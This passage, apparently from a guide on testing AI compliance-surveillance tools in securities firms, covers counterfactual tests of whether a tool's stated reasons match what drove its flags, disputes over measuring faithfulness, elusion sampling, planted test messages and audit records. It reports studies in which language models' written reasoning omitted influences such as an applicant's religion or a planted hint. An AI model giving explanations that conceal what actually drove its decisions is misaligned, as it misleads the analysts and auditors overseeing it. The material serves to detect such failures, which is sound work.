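If the desk made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5 percent of the time. A team that tests 20 details with that cutoff should expect about one false positive, so it should use a stricter cutoff of about 9.1. The value of 11.4 still exceeds it. The team would then read the reasons for those 55 messages to see whether any mention the desk.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this test for seven language models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They tested each detail on 766 to 2,500 inputs. They called an influence unmentioned if the models' reasoning cited it as a justification in at most 30 percent of the pairs where the decision changed. When they changed only a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7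 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the pairs where its decision changed. The unmentioned influences they found shifted decisions by 1.5 to 6 points, so a firm that tries 50 messages will probably miss effects of this size.

They also checked the test by secretly instructing a model to favor certain details. The test detected 34 of 40 such biases. A firm that controls its tool's instructions could run the same check.

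It is hard to change only one thing. A quality check in that study rejected 42 percent of the candidate details because of problems such as edits that also changed something else. In a securities firm, changing the sender's desk from equities to research may also change what the sender is allowed to discuss, so a different result from the tool might be correct.

The tool passes if no tested detail significantly changes how often it flags messages. A pass doesn't rule out effects from details that nobody thought to test. The test can also miss a detail that adds flags to some messages and removes them from others. If 30 messages are flagged only with the detail and another 30 only without it, the McNemar statistic is zero. Comparing the total number of changed verdicts with the number that change when unedited messages are rerun would reveal such an effect.

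### Planting a cue, and deciding what counts as a mention

The team can also plant a cue that the tool should notice, as researchers did with hints. The team adds a sentence such as "Delete this after you read it" to copies of several hundred harmless messages, then submits both the originals and the copies. If the tool flags only the copy of a message, the added sentence almost certainly caused the flag, and the tool's stated reason should mention it. Some verdicts will change by chance, and the team can estimate how many from the reruns.

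A firm could set the pass mark at 95 percent of these reasons and test the tool with several different cues, placed at various points in long threads. A tool that passes might still describe an obvious cue accurately but omit a subtle one, or one that would embarrass the vendor.

The result can depend heavily on how the tester decides whether a reason mentions the cue. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automated classifiers to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning from the earlier hint experiment.

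| Classifier | Share counted as faithful |
|---|---|
| A search for set phrases such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The same search, with three language models judging the texts it missed | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

For hints about a professor's opinion, the acknowledgement rate was 97.3 percent when measured by the search with the three models and 53.9 percent when measured by Sonnet. Young describes a common pattern in which a model's explanation mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the problem and also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as acknowledging the hint. Sonnet doesn't, because the explanation presents the model's own analysis as the reason for its answer. Young considers both readings defensible and had no human labels to compare them with.

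The choice also affects how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models under the phrase search with three judges but seventh under Sonnet, so a vendor could honestly advertise either result.

Suppose a tool gives this reason for flagging the broker's message: "The sender mentions another phone, but the main concern is a call timed just before results." The reason would pass a phrase search for "phone", but a strict reader would say it dismisses the phone. The removal test shows that the flag depended on the phone, so the reason puts the emphasis in the wrong place.

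Measures can even disagree about whether a change helped. Luo and colleagues told models to ignore any opinion the user expressed. Qwen3.5-9B's score for mentioning the hint when it changed the answer fell from 0.225 to 0.019. But the correlation between actual and credited influences rose from 0.27 to 0.48, perhaps because the hint now had less influence to report.

Young recommends using at least two classifiers, reporting the range of their results, and publishing the exact instructions given to any AI judge. Running Sonnet on all 10,276 cases cost $48.99, so a firm can reasonably expect this of a vendor. I would also have two of the firm's analysts read a hundred of the reasons, since the firm cares most about how its own analysts interpret them.

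### Predicting the verdict from the reason

A useful reason should help a reader predict how the tool will treat a similar message. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) turned this idea into a test for language models. In a firm's version, reviewers see a flagged message and then an edited copy, and predict whether the tool will flag the copy. They see the tool's written reason for some messages but not for others, and never see a score or highlighting.

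The two edited messages could be "Call my other phone" and "Call before the numbers come out". A reviewer given a reason that mentions the phone will probably predict that the tool flags the first and not the second, and be right both times. A reviewer given a reason that mentions inside information will probably predict the opposite and be wrong both times, which is worse than the expected result of guessing at random.

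To reliably detect an improvement from 60 to 70 percent accuracy, the test needs about 360 predictions with reasons and 360 without, or 36 in total from each of 20 reviewers. The two-point gain in accuracy in Hong and Roth's experiment with people could easily be chance. Participants' average confidence still rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, so a firm can't replace the test by asking reviewers whether the reasons help. Using an AI to make the predictions would cost less, but in that experiment the AI judge's predictions matched people's only about 60 percent of the time.

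The result of the test also depends on which edited messages the firm uses. In the same experiment, explanations raised people's accuracy from 76 to 82 percent on questions the researchers edited by adding context, but lowered it from 56 to 54 percent on questions written by GPT-3.5. Mayne and colleagues warn against random word insertions and cases so different that the predictor has to guess what the model knows. They used real cases that differed from the original in at most two features. A firm could search its archive for messages close to the flagged one.

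The firm might require that the gain be ten points and that no more than one reason in twenty lead most reviewers to the wrong answer.

A pass doesn't prove that the reason describes this model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave an AI predictor the step-by-step reasoning that one model, Llama, wrote about reading-comprehension questions. This raised the predictor's accuracy by 24 points for Llama's own answers and by 18 points for other models' answers, so most of the benefit evidently came from information about the questions. In surveillance, a reason that restates the firm's policy well could help reviewers in the same way.

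### Reasons written from recorded evidence

A vendor can calculate an attribution for a flagged message, store it, and have a language model put it into words, instead of asking a model why it flagged the message. Anyone with the stored values can then check the written explanation against them.

In *NOTAI.AI*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) built such a system to detect AI-written text. A classifier combines 22 measurements of a text, such as average word length, and a version of SHAP calculates how much each one contributed to the result. A language model, Gemma, then receives the verdict, the measurements and the largest contributions, and writes a short explanation. Automatic checks of 500 explanations found no invented measurements and no errors about whether a measurement pointed towards AI or human writing. One AI judge rated 98.6 percent of the explanations it assessed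 as faithful to the evidence, and another rated 94.5 percent.

The judges agreed on 93.8 percent of the explanations that both rated, but two judges who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.103. The judges mostly disagreed about which explanations were faulty, and one judge came from the same family of models as the model that wrote the explanations. The automatic checks are therefore more convincing evidence than the judges' ratings.

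All of these checks compare the text with the attribution, so none can show whether the verdict is right. In a separate test, the detector wrongly labeled 71 of 1,340 human-written texts as AI-written. An explanation of one of those verdicts could report every contribution correctly and pass these checks, but the author would still be wrongly accused. Similarly, a surveillance tool's explanation could accurately show why the tool flagged a harmless email.

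The system's interface also lets users subtract a measurement's contribution and see an adjusted result, with a warning that this isn't a rerun. The broker's message shows why the warning is needed. The timing phrase has a Shapley value of 0.19, and subtracting that from the score of 0.91 gives 0.72, which is below the threshold. A user would conclude that the flag depended on the timing, but rerunning the system without the phrase gives 0.86, which is still above the threshold.

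Fluent wording may add little to the stored evidence. In Hong and Roth's comparison, a fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence improved the AI predictor's accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while having a language model rewrite the selected evidence improved it by about 2 points. Templates that named only single words made almost no difference. A firm offered a polished paragraph might do better to ask for the most influential sentence instead.

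### What access each test needs

Many firms buy surveillance software that shows them flags and reasons but doesn't give them access to the model. They can still run most of these tests if the vendor lets them submit test messages.

| Test | What the firm needs | Possible with a closed product? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited phrase | Results for edited messages, preferably with scores | Yes, but less precise without scores |
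| Run the same message again | Repeated runs without stored answers | Yes, if the vendor can turn off storage |
| Change an irrelevant detail | Results for hundreds of pairs, with editable sender details | Yes, if the test system accepts edited sender details |
| Plant a cue | Results for edited messages and the full written reason | Yes |
| Predict the verdict | Results for edited messages and several hours of reviewers' time | Yes |
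| Compare the text with the attribution | The stored contribution of each word or feature | Only if the vendor exports it |

If the tool doesn't give scores, the firm sees only whether a message is flagged. The firm can still reject the timing reason, because the message stays flagged when the timing phrase is removed. But a fall in the score from 0.91 to 0.81 would look the same as no change. The firm can partly make up for this by testing more messages.

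Every test also needs a fixed model version. If the vendor updates the model between the tests of the original message and the edited one, the update may have caused any difference in the results. The firm should record the version with each result and repeat a small set of tests after every update, using messages that the vendor hasn't seen.

If the vendor does not accept test messages, the firm can look in its archive for near-identical messages that received different verdicts, such as the same market note sent from two desks. These pairs are weaker evidence because the recipients and the rest of the thread usually differ too. The firm can also have the vendor run the tests on messages the firm chooses and return each message's result, along with the model version and the rule for what counts as a mention.

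## What sampling can show about flagged and unflagged messages

A tool can give an accurate reason for every flag and still miss most violations. For example, *Market Watch 79* (2024), a newsletter from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes how an unnamed firm, Firm B, built a model to detect insider dealing in corporate bonds. The model was meant to raise an alert when a bond's price moved sharply soon after someone traded it. Because of a coding mistake, it raised one only if the firm also traded that bond on the day the price moved, so it could miss suspicious trades in bonds that rarely change hands.

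The fault went unnoticed for years, partly because the alerts that did appear were good. Some led to formal reports of suspicious trading, and the firm took this as a sign that the model worked. Reviewing those alerts more carefully wouldn't have revealed the fault. Compliance staff discovered it only after the front office reported a concern and staff found no matching alert.

### What the queue can show

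Staff at a large firm might send 10 million messages a day, 100 of which break a rule. If the firm's surveillance tool has a recall of 80 percent, it flags 80 of the violations. If it also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless messages, that adds about 10,000 flags. Analysts then receive about 10,080 flags, and the tool's precision is 80/10,080, or about 0.8 percent.

People use "false positive rate" for both the share of harmless messages that a tool flags and the share of flagged messages that are harmless. For this tool, the first is 0.1 percent and the second is 99.2 percent. A-Team Insight uses the second meaning when it reports that some firms put their false positive rate as high as 99 percent. A vendor using the first meaning could correctly say that the same tool has a rate of 0.1 percent.

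Reading flags reveals precision but not recall, because a much worse tool could produce the same queue.

| | 100 violations a day | 800 violations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Violations missed | 20 | 720 |
| Recall | 80% | 10% |

To tell these two situations apart, someone has to look at messages the tool didn't flag.

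### Elusion tests

Lawyers faced this problem earlier in electronic discovery, where each side in a lawsuit searches its own archives for documents it must hand over. The archives are usually too large to read in full. Roitblat (2007), in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, proposed checking a random sample of the documents that a search did not return for relevant ones. Roitblat called the share of relevant documents among those not returned "elusion", and this kind of check is now called an elusion test.

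Roitblat recounts a 1985 study by Blair and Maron that shows why lawyers had good reason to check their searches. In a lawsuit over a San Francisco commuter train that failed to stop at the end of the line, the lawyers and their paralegals searched about 40,000 documents and believed they had found more than 75 percent of the relevant ones, but they had found about 20 percent. People on the railway's side had written about "the unfortunate incident", while the victims' side called it an accident or a disaster. On one issue the lawyers thought three search terms would be enough, but Blair and Maron found 26 more. A surveillance word list can also miss relevant messages because people use words that aren't on it.

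Roitblat's test uses an "accept on zero" rule. If the sample contains no relevant documents, the search passes. Otherwise the lawyers revise the search and draw a new sample. The law firm Hunton describes a court ruling that an elusion test was a reasonable and proportional way to check a keyword search.

The test is much harder to apply to surveillance because violations are rare. At the invented firm, the tool misses 20 violations among about 9.99 million unflagged messages, an elusion rate of two in a million. A random sample drawn over many such days would need about 1.5 million messages to have a 95 percent chance of including even one missed violation. Reading them at two minutes each would take 50,000 hours.

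Estimating recall directly would take even more work. An estimate within three percentage points at 98 percent confidence requires a random sample containing 1,508 relevant documents, according to Roitblat's formula. With one violation per 100,000 messages, the firm would have to read about 150 million messages to find that many.

### What a clean sample proves

If a share p of the unflagged messages are violations, the chance that a random sample of n messages contains none is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

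p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large samples, this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A sample of 300 clean messages therefore supports, at most, the claim that the elusion rate is below about 1 percent.

| Clean messages in the sample | Upper bound on the elusion rate | Violations that could remain in 10 million unflagged messages |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | About 580,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100,000 |
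| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10,000 |
| 1.5 million | 0.0002% | About 20 |

A firm that reads 300 unflagged messages would probably find no violations even if there were thousands a day. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples with no hits can give a misleading impression of perfect recall. Roitblat similarly says in e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) that a clean sample doesn't prove that the search missed nothing.

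Even larger samples can leave a lot of uncertainty. Lawyers often sample about 2,400 documents because that gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95 percent confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399. In a patent dispute over a neck-worn cooling fan, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had set aside and found two that it should have produced, according to the decision on FindLaw.

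Scaling up from two in 2,397 gives an estimate of about 490 missed documents, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 1,780. Suppose the company had already produced 2,000 relevant documents. Its recall could then have been anywhere from 53 to 97 percent. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that vendors and commentators "grossly exaggerated" how accurately samples can measure recall, and that quoting a margin of error for the sample helps them exaggerate.

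Drawing new samples until one is clean also weakens the result. If the true elusion rate is 1 percent, a sample of 300 has about a 5 percent chance of being clean. If a firm draws ten such samples and the changes it makes between them don't lower the rate, it has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one clean sample. It should therefore report every sample it drew.

### When reviewers miss violations in the sample

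These bounds assume that the people reading the sample recognize every violation in it, which is optimistic given how many planted errors doctors missed in AI-drafted replies.

If reviewers catch 60 percent of violations and find none in a sample of 300, the rate of violations they would catch is at most about 1 percent of messages. The upper bound on the true violation rate is then about 1.7 percent (1 percent divided by 0.6). The 60 percent is usually an estimate. If it comes from a test in which a reviewer caught 12 of 20 planted violations, the true catch rate could be as low as 36 percent, which would raise the bound to almost 2.8 percent.

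When reviewers do mark some messages as violations, the firm can correct for false alarms as well. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (marked rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of violations that reviewers mark, and specificity is the share of harmless messages that they leave unmarked. Suppose reviewers with a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 99 percent mark 20 of 1,000 messages. The formula gives a true rate of 1.7 percent, or 17 violations. The reviewers caught about ten of these and missed about seven. The other ten or so messages they marked were harmless.

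The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If specificity is 98 percent instead of 99, the estimated rate falls from 1.7 percent to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when reviewers are barely better than chance.

A firm could have a language model read the sample instead, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to AI reviewers. But the correction can't produce an estimate for a check that never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch. Taken at face value, that result would put the rate of faulty conversations below about 3 percent, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects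 in the same batch. The check had a measured sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100 percent, which makes both the numerator and the denominator of the correction zero.

This happened because nobody had connected an AI judge's notes to the check. The judge had noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations in a larger set, but the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed test condition. A surveillance team could make the same mistake if it counted only formal escalations and ignored its reviewers' comments.

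### Sampling AI-written drafts

Sampling is more useful for AI-written drafts because errors in them are likely to be more common than misconduct across all staff messages. The third column of this table is based on the assumption that reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors.

| Share of drafts with an error | Chance that a sample of 50 contains one | Chance that reviewers find one |
|---|---|---|
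| 10% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 5% | 92% | 78% |
| 1% | 39% | 26% |

A sample of 50 would almost certainly reveal a problem as common as the 10 percent noncompliance rate that FINRA's staff found in communications filed after use. But if 1 percent of drafts have an error, the sample will miss all of them six times in ten. At that rate, a tool that writes 20,000 client emails a month could send out 200 faulty ones even though the monthly sample usually contained no errors.

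The table's figures also depend on errors occurring independently, which they often don't in AI-written text. If the tool takes a wrong yield figure from a database, the error may appear in every summary it writes that week. Suppose the 50 drafts come from five batches, and an error affects either all of a batch or none of it. The firm then has only five independent observations. If 10 percent of batches are faulty, it will miss the problem 59 percent of the time. Taking one draft from each of 50 batches would restore the original odds without adding to the number of drafts reviewed.

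### Looking where violations are more likely

A firm can get more from the same reading time by dividing messages into groups, or strata, and sampling some groups more heavily. Suppose 12 of the 20 missed violations are among 200,000 messages that either scored just below the threshold or came from staff with a disciplinary history. A random sample of about 50,000 messages from this group would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one of the violations. A random sample from all unflagged messages would need 1.5 million messages for the same chance.

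To estimate the number of missed violations, the firm has to weight the violations it finds in each sample. If it reads 10,000 messages from the high-risk group, each one represents 20. If it reads another 10,000 from the remaining 9.79 million, each represents 979. One violation in each sample gives an estimate of about 1,000 missed violations, of which 979 come from the single low-risk message. If the low-risk sample is clean, that group could still contain about 2,900 violations. Risk-weighted sampling is a good way to find violations, but a clean high-risk sample is little evidence that the remaining messages are clean.

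When a change to a tool removes alerts, those alerts are an obvious group to sample. A-Team Insight reports that one firm used language-model tuning to cut its alerts from about 900,000 to 16,000. That is a good result if the 884,000 removed alerts were all harmless. The firm could check by sampling them, though even a sample of 3,000 with no violations would leave room for almost 900 missed violations.

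Flags that analysts have closed may be the best place to look for missed violations. If the analysts at the invented firm recognize 60 percent of the violations they see, they escalate 48 of the 80 flagged violations and close the other 32. About one closed flag in 300 is then a violation, and a random sample of about 940 closed flags has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The whole process catches 48 percent of violations, although the tool flags 80 percent.

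Sampling in electronic discovery can already include these cases. According to the law firm Sidley, the documents to sample in the cooling-fan dispute included those that reviewers had read and judged irrelevant, as well as those that matched no search term. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* likewise argues that recall should describe the overall effort, and criticizes the idea that software needs validation but manual review does not.

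### Planted test messages

Because real violations are so rare, a firm may learn more by planting test messages. It writes messages that break a rule, sends them through the normal channels, and counts how many the tool flags and how many of those the analysts escalate. If the tool flags 80 of 100 planted messages, its recall on such messages is probably between 71 and 87 percent. The firm would learn more from those 100 messages than from reading hundreds of thousands of random ones.

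Many firms already do something similar for cybersecurity. In the Investment Adviser Association's *2018 Investment Management Compliance Testing Survey*, firms commonly said they had improved their defenses by running phishing tests, in which they send employees fake malicious emails to see who falls for them.

The result holds for real violations only if the planted ones are about as hard to detect. Test writers tend to produce clear examples, and they may borrow phrases from the same policy that the vendor used to build the tool. At Firm B, for example, a planted trade in a popular bond would have triggered an alert, because the firm would probably have traded that bond again on the day its price moved. Only a test with a rarely traded bond would have exposed the fault.

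Planted tests give the strongest evidence when they fail. The FCA also describes Firm A, whose insider-dealing model needed a news feed that nobody had switched on. The model raised no alerts for more than three years, and the firm learned of this only when the FCA asked about suspicious trading. A realistic test could have revealed the problem on the first day.

A good set of planted messages should include indirect wording, violations spread over several short chats, and rewritten versions of cases that were discovered through complaints. Someone outside the surveillance team should keep the list of planted messages, so that analysts don't know which messages are tests and nobody investigates an innocent broker. The firm also has to exclude the planted messages from its violation statistics.

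### A second reader or a second detector

If two people independently read the same sample, the overlap between their findings shows roughly how many violations both missed. Suppose Ana finds 12 violations, Ben finds 10, and six are on both lists. Ana found six of Ben's ten, so she caught about 60 percent of all the violations, and the sample contains about 12/0.6 = 20. Together they found 16, which leaves about four that neither noticed.

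Ecologists use the same reasoning to count animals by catching, marking and releasing them. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to document review. The method estimates how many relevant documents reviewers haven't yet found, so they can stop when they reach a target recall.

The estimate is too optimistic if Ana and Ben both miss the same violations, such as carefully worded hints, because those appear on neither list. The readers should at least work separately, and Ben shouldn't see Ana's decision or the tool's written reason.

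A firm can make the same comparison with two detectors, which can both scan all 10 million messages. Analysts then need to read only the messages that at least one detector flagged. Suppose the first detector finds 80 of the 100 violations and the second finds 60.

| | Independent errors | Similar errors |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found by both | 48 | 57 |
| Estimated total (80 × 60 / overlap) | 100 | 84 |
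| Estimated recall of the first detector | 80% | 95% |
| Violations missed by both | 8 | 17 |

In the second column, 17 violations a day escape both detectors, more than twice as many as in the first. The firm would still conclude that its main detector is excellent and that almost nothing escapes both.

Language models tend to make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. A more accurate second model may therefore be less independent of the first.

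*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger effect, with models that missed a question choosing the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. This is an argument against requiring a majority of surveillance detectors to agree before flagging a message. Flagging every message that any detector picks out would catch more, but it would also add false alarms.

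A second model can still find errors the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model plus one by a different company's model found 56.7 percent, which still left more than four in ten undetected. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the other company's strongest model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

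A firm can also learn what a new tool misses by comparing its alerts with those of the tool it replaces. In the discussion between Deloitte and Global Relay, the speakers argue that a new system with 45 good alerts out of 50 is better than an old one with 10 good alerts out of 100, even if the new system misses those 10. They advise firms not to fixate on the old alerts it fails to reproduce. They are right that the new system is better, since it finds four and a half times as many violations. But if it misses all 10, its recall is at most 45 out of 55, or 82 percent. Those 10 messages are the firm's best evidence of what the new system can't detect, so the firm should study them before switching off the old one.

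### How samples go out of date

A sample describes only the tool and the messages that existed when the firm drew it. Suppose a firm reads 300 unflagged messages every month for a year and finds no violations. If the tool and the kinds of messages have not changed, the firm can pool all 3,600 messages, which gives an upper bound of about 0.08 percent on the violation rate among unflagged messages. But if the vendor updates the model every month, only 300 of those messages test the current version, and its upper bound is still about 1 percent.

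After an update, the firm can still use its old samples. It can run the new version on messages it has already read and on past planted tests, and look for violations that the new version no longer flags. Software developers call this regression testing, and the FCA suggests that firms consider it when changes to other systems could affect surveillance. Regression testing can't detect a weakness that shows up only in new kinds of messages, such as those from a recently adopted chat app.

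A clean sample of last month's emails is poor evidence about an updated drafting tool if the new model makes different mistakes. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA found some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their AI systems changed.

### What firms and regulators report

Regulators rarely set a sample size. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) states that no rule prescribes a minimum percentage for random review of electronic correspondence, but the amount must be reasonable for the firm. It suggests reading a higher percentage of emails from people with a disciplinary history. It also recommends that firms using a word list consider adding random review, partly because staff can avoid the listed words. Firms don't have to read every message that matches the list, as long as their written procedures explain why.

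Enforcement cases provide a few figures. Vigilant (2024) describes a settlement in which FINRA faulted a firm's procedures for not setting sample sizes, among other gaps. By its account, the firm adequately reviewed only 0.26 percent of emails from a period of about four years. The firm had also used its own name as a search term, which matched almost every email, and it paid a $45,000 fine. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles FINRA Charges for Inadequate Supervisory System* reports a $32,500 fine for Wilson-Davis, which reviewed too few emails (100 a week) and had a poorly designed word list.

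A percentage means little unless the number of messages is also given. At a small firm with 2,000 emails a week, 0.26 percent is about five emails. At the invented firm with 10 million messages a day, it is 26,000, and a clean random sample of that size would indicate an elusion rate below about 0.012 percent.

Surveys report how many firms test their communications, but not how much those firms read. Of the investment advisers who answered the relevant questions in the Investment Adviser Association's *2024 Investment Management Compliance Testing Survey* (2024), 68 percent periodically checked employees' emails for terms that might reveal unrecorded communication, and a third spot-checked a sample of the marketing materials in use.

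Sampling can't catch problems in messages that never entered the review system. FINRA found that one broker-dealer had failed to review about 3.5 million emails and had overlooked that some employees' accounts were missing from its review queue, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Fined for Failing to Review Internal Communications*. Mondaq describes a similar case at Santander Investment Securities, which changed its email server without making sure that its capture process would still work. The firm also didn't monitor how many emails reached its review platform. A daily count of messages for each employee and channel would be an easy way to catch such gaps.

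British evidence is mostly about trade surveillance, but the same methods apply to messages. In 2023 the FCA examined how nine investment banks tested the models they used to detect staff trading ahead of client orders. Most tested the models in some way every year. About half concentrated on calibration, meaning settings such as alert thresholds, although the faults at Firms A and B were in the data and the code respectively. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported in November 2026 a further FCA warning to wholesale banks after failures that had led to undetected monitoring gaps.

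The FCA has also found weak checks on analysts' decisions. JD Supra summarizes findings that analysts at some firms often reviewed alerts poorly and closed some they should have escalated. PwC reports that firms that outsourced surveillance sometimes had little or no quality assurance on how reviewers sorted alerts. Such a firm could start by having someone reread a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the original decisions. This requires far less reading than searching unflagged messages, and it may turn up more violations.

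## What records, sign-offs and tool validation can prove

A firm can learn little from rereading a closed alert unless it has kept what the first reviewer saw. This is also true of an approved draft, which an examiner may ask about years after the client received it.

In one example, an adviser's AI tool looked up the Harbor Income Fund's fact sheet and a client's file, then wrote a reply suggesting the fund to the client, who was close to retirement. The adviser deleted the comparison with a savings account and submitted the rest. A second model screened the draft, scored it 0.84 and displayed a reason: "May recommend a fund without a stated basis." Maria, a principal, opened the draft at 10:14:05 and approved it at 10:14:19.

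### What an auditor can learn from one decision

A complete record of Maria's decision has ten parts.

| Part | What an auditor can verify from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What the adviser asked for, and which facts the adviser supplied | Whether those facts were true |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the 5.2 percent return matches the fact sheet | Whether the model took the figure from there |
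| Output | The words the model produced | Why it produced them |
| Edits | What the adviser deleted or added | Whether the adviser checked the rest |
| Model version | Which version the software reported using | Whether the vendor changed anything under the same version name |
| Score | Whether 0.84 was above the firm's threshold | Whether drafts with that score usually break a rule |
| Explanation shown | The reason on Maria's screen | Whether the score depended on that reason |
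| Reviewer | Whose account approved the draft | Who was at the keyboard |
| Time | How long the draft was open | Whether Maria spent that time reading |
| Decision | That someone clicked "approve" | Whether Maria had good grounds for approving |

The firm should keep a copy of the fact sheet rather than a link, because the link may lead to a newer edition by the time anyone checks. It should also keep the threshold that applied that day and the explanation exactly as Maria saw it. If the software writes a new explanation each time someone opens the file, an auditor may read one that Maria never saw. If software drafts the reviewer's comments, the firm needs to keep the original drafts so that others can later tell the reviewer's words from the tool's.

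These records are most useful after an error. If the return on the fact sheet should have been 4.2 percent, the firm can use the retrieval log to find every draft that relied on the sheet, and the archive to find every client who received one. A firm that kept only the approved texts would have to search them for the wrong figure, and could miss any that expressed it differently. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for AI. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework suggests that after an AI error a bank may identify everyone affected, assess each person's harm and independently verify that the correction is complete.

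Records are less useful for establishing why a model did something. When a US consumer lender turns down an applicant, the law requires its stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it considered. The OCC's framework rates AI uses partly on whether an output can be traced to a rationale that would meet such duties. FINRA has no equivalent requirement for the reason given for a flag, so a broker-dealer can keep an exact copy of a false explanation without breaking a record rule.

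### How a log can disprove a review

After the adviser's deletion, the Harbor reply has 32 words, which take about eight seconds to read. Maria's 14 seconds were enough to read it carefully, but she could also have glanced at it and done something else. They were hardly enough to open the fact sheet and the client's file as well. If the log shows that she opened neither, and she commented "figures checked", an auditor has good reason to ask how she checked them.

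Timing is therefore better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. An analyst who closes 240 alerts in 12 minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each, too little to read most emails. But there may be an innocent explanation, since all 240 messages could be copies of the same newsletter, so the auditor has to look at the messages as well as the timestamps.

Firms could log more, such as scrolling and opened attachments, but reviewers who know about the log can scroll to the bottom and open every attachment without reading anything. Planted errors are harder to catch without reading. If Maria catches 18 of 20 errors planted in her ordinary queue, the firm has decent evidence that she usually reads with care, but it still has no evidence about what she did at 10:14.

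In the email review enforcement cases described earlier, the proof came from counts, search settings and lists of accounts. At the firms whose messages never reached the review system, auditors would have had to compare the review queue with a list of employees or the mail server's totals to find the gap, because the review records would not have shown it.

According to the published accounts, none of these cases depended on whether a reviewer had read a particular message before signing off on it. For a firm that uses AI, the equivalent evidence would probably be a threshold that someone raised to shrink the queue, a detector that produced no alerts for months, or a large batch of items closed a few seconds apart.

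FINRA also currently favors looking at a firm's overall system. Mondaq's *FINRA President And CEO Robert Cook Provides Update On 'FINRA Forward'* reports Cook's account of how FINRA handles "off-channel" messages, which staff send on apps the firm doesn't record. FINRA looks at whether a firm maintains reasonable policies and procedures, and accepts that a strong program may not prevent every individual lapse. It will still bring cases where it finds underlying misconduct or a genuine breakdown in supervision. A firm will want records of how it ran its review, because without them one missed message can look much like a breakdown.

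### Which records the rules require

The rules clearly cover only about four of the ten parts of Maria's record: the text the firm sends, the reviewer, the date and the decision. For correspondence and internal messages, FINRA's supervision rule requires evidence that identifies the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant problem. It doesn't mention prompts, scores or explanations.

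Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep the communications they receive and send, including internal ones, that relate to their "business as such". They must keep them for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Since a 2022 amendment, a firm can store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or in a system that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. Both methods protect a record after the firm creates it, but neither ensures that the record is accurate. If a reviewer types "figures checked" without checking them, the firm will keep that false statement for three years.

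Advisers Act Rule 204-2 lists the books and records an investment adviser must keep, including written communications about recommendations, advice, client orders and the movement of client money. Advisers generally keep these for five years.

Both rules predate chatbots and AI notetakers, and lawyers disagree about how they apply. An adviser might give a chatbot the prompt "Write to Mrs. Lane about the Harbor fund and mention her retirement". If a communication needs a person at each end, this prompt doesn't qualify, because it goes only to a machine. But it may contain a proposed recommendation, and it may be the only evidence that the mention of retirement came from the adviser and not the model.

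Recordkeeping rules have traditionally not covered conversations, but when an AI notetaker transcribes one, the adviser may have a record that no one decided to write. The law firm Cooley argues that Rule 204-2 covers AI-generated notes, summaries and transcripts, because the term "record" includes transcribed information of any type. A more cautious article in the National Law Review found no AI-specific rule on transcripts, but said several existing provisions might apply.

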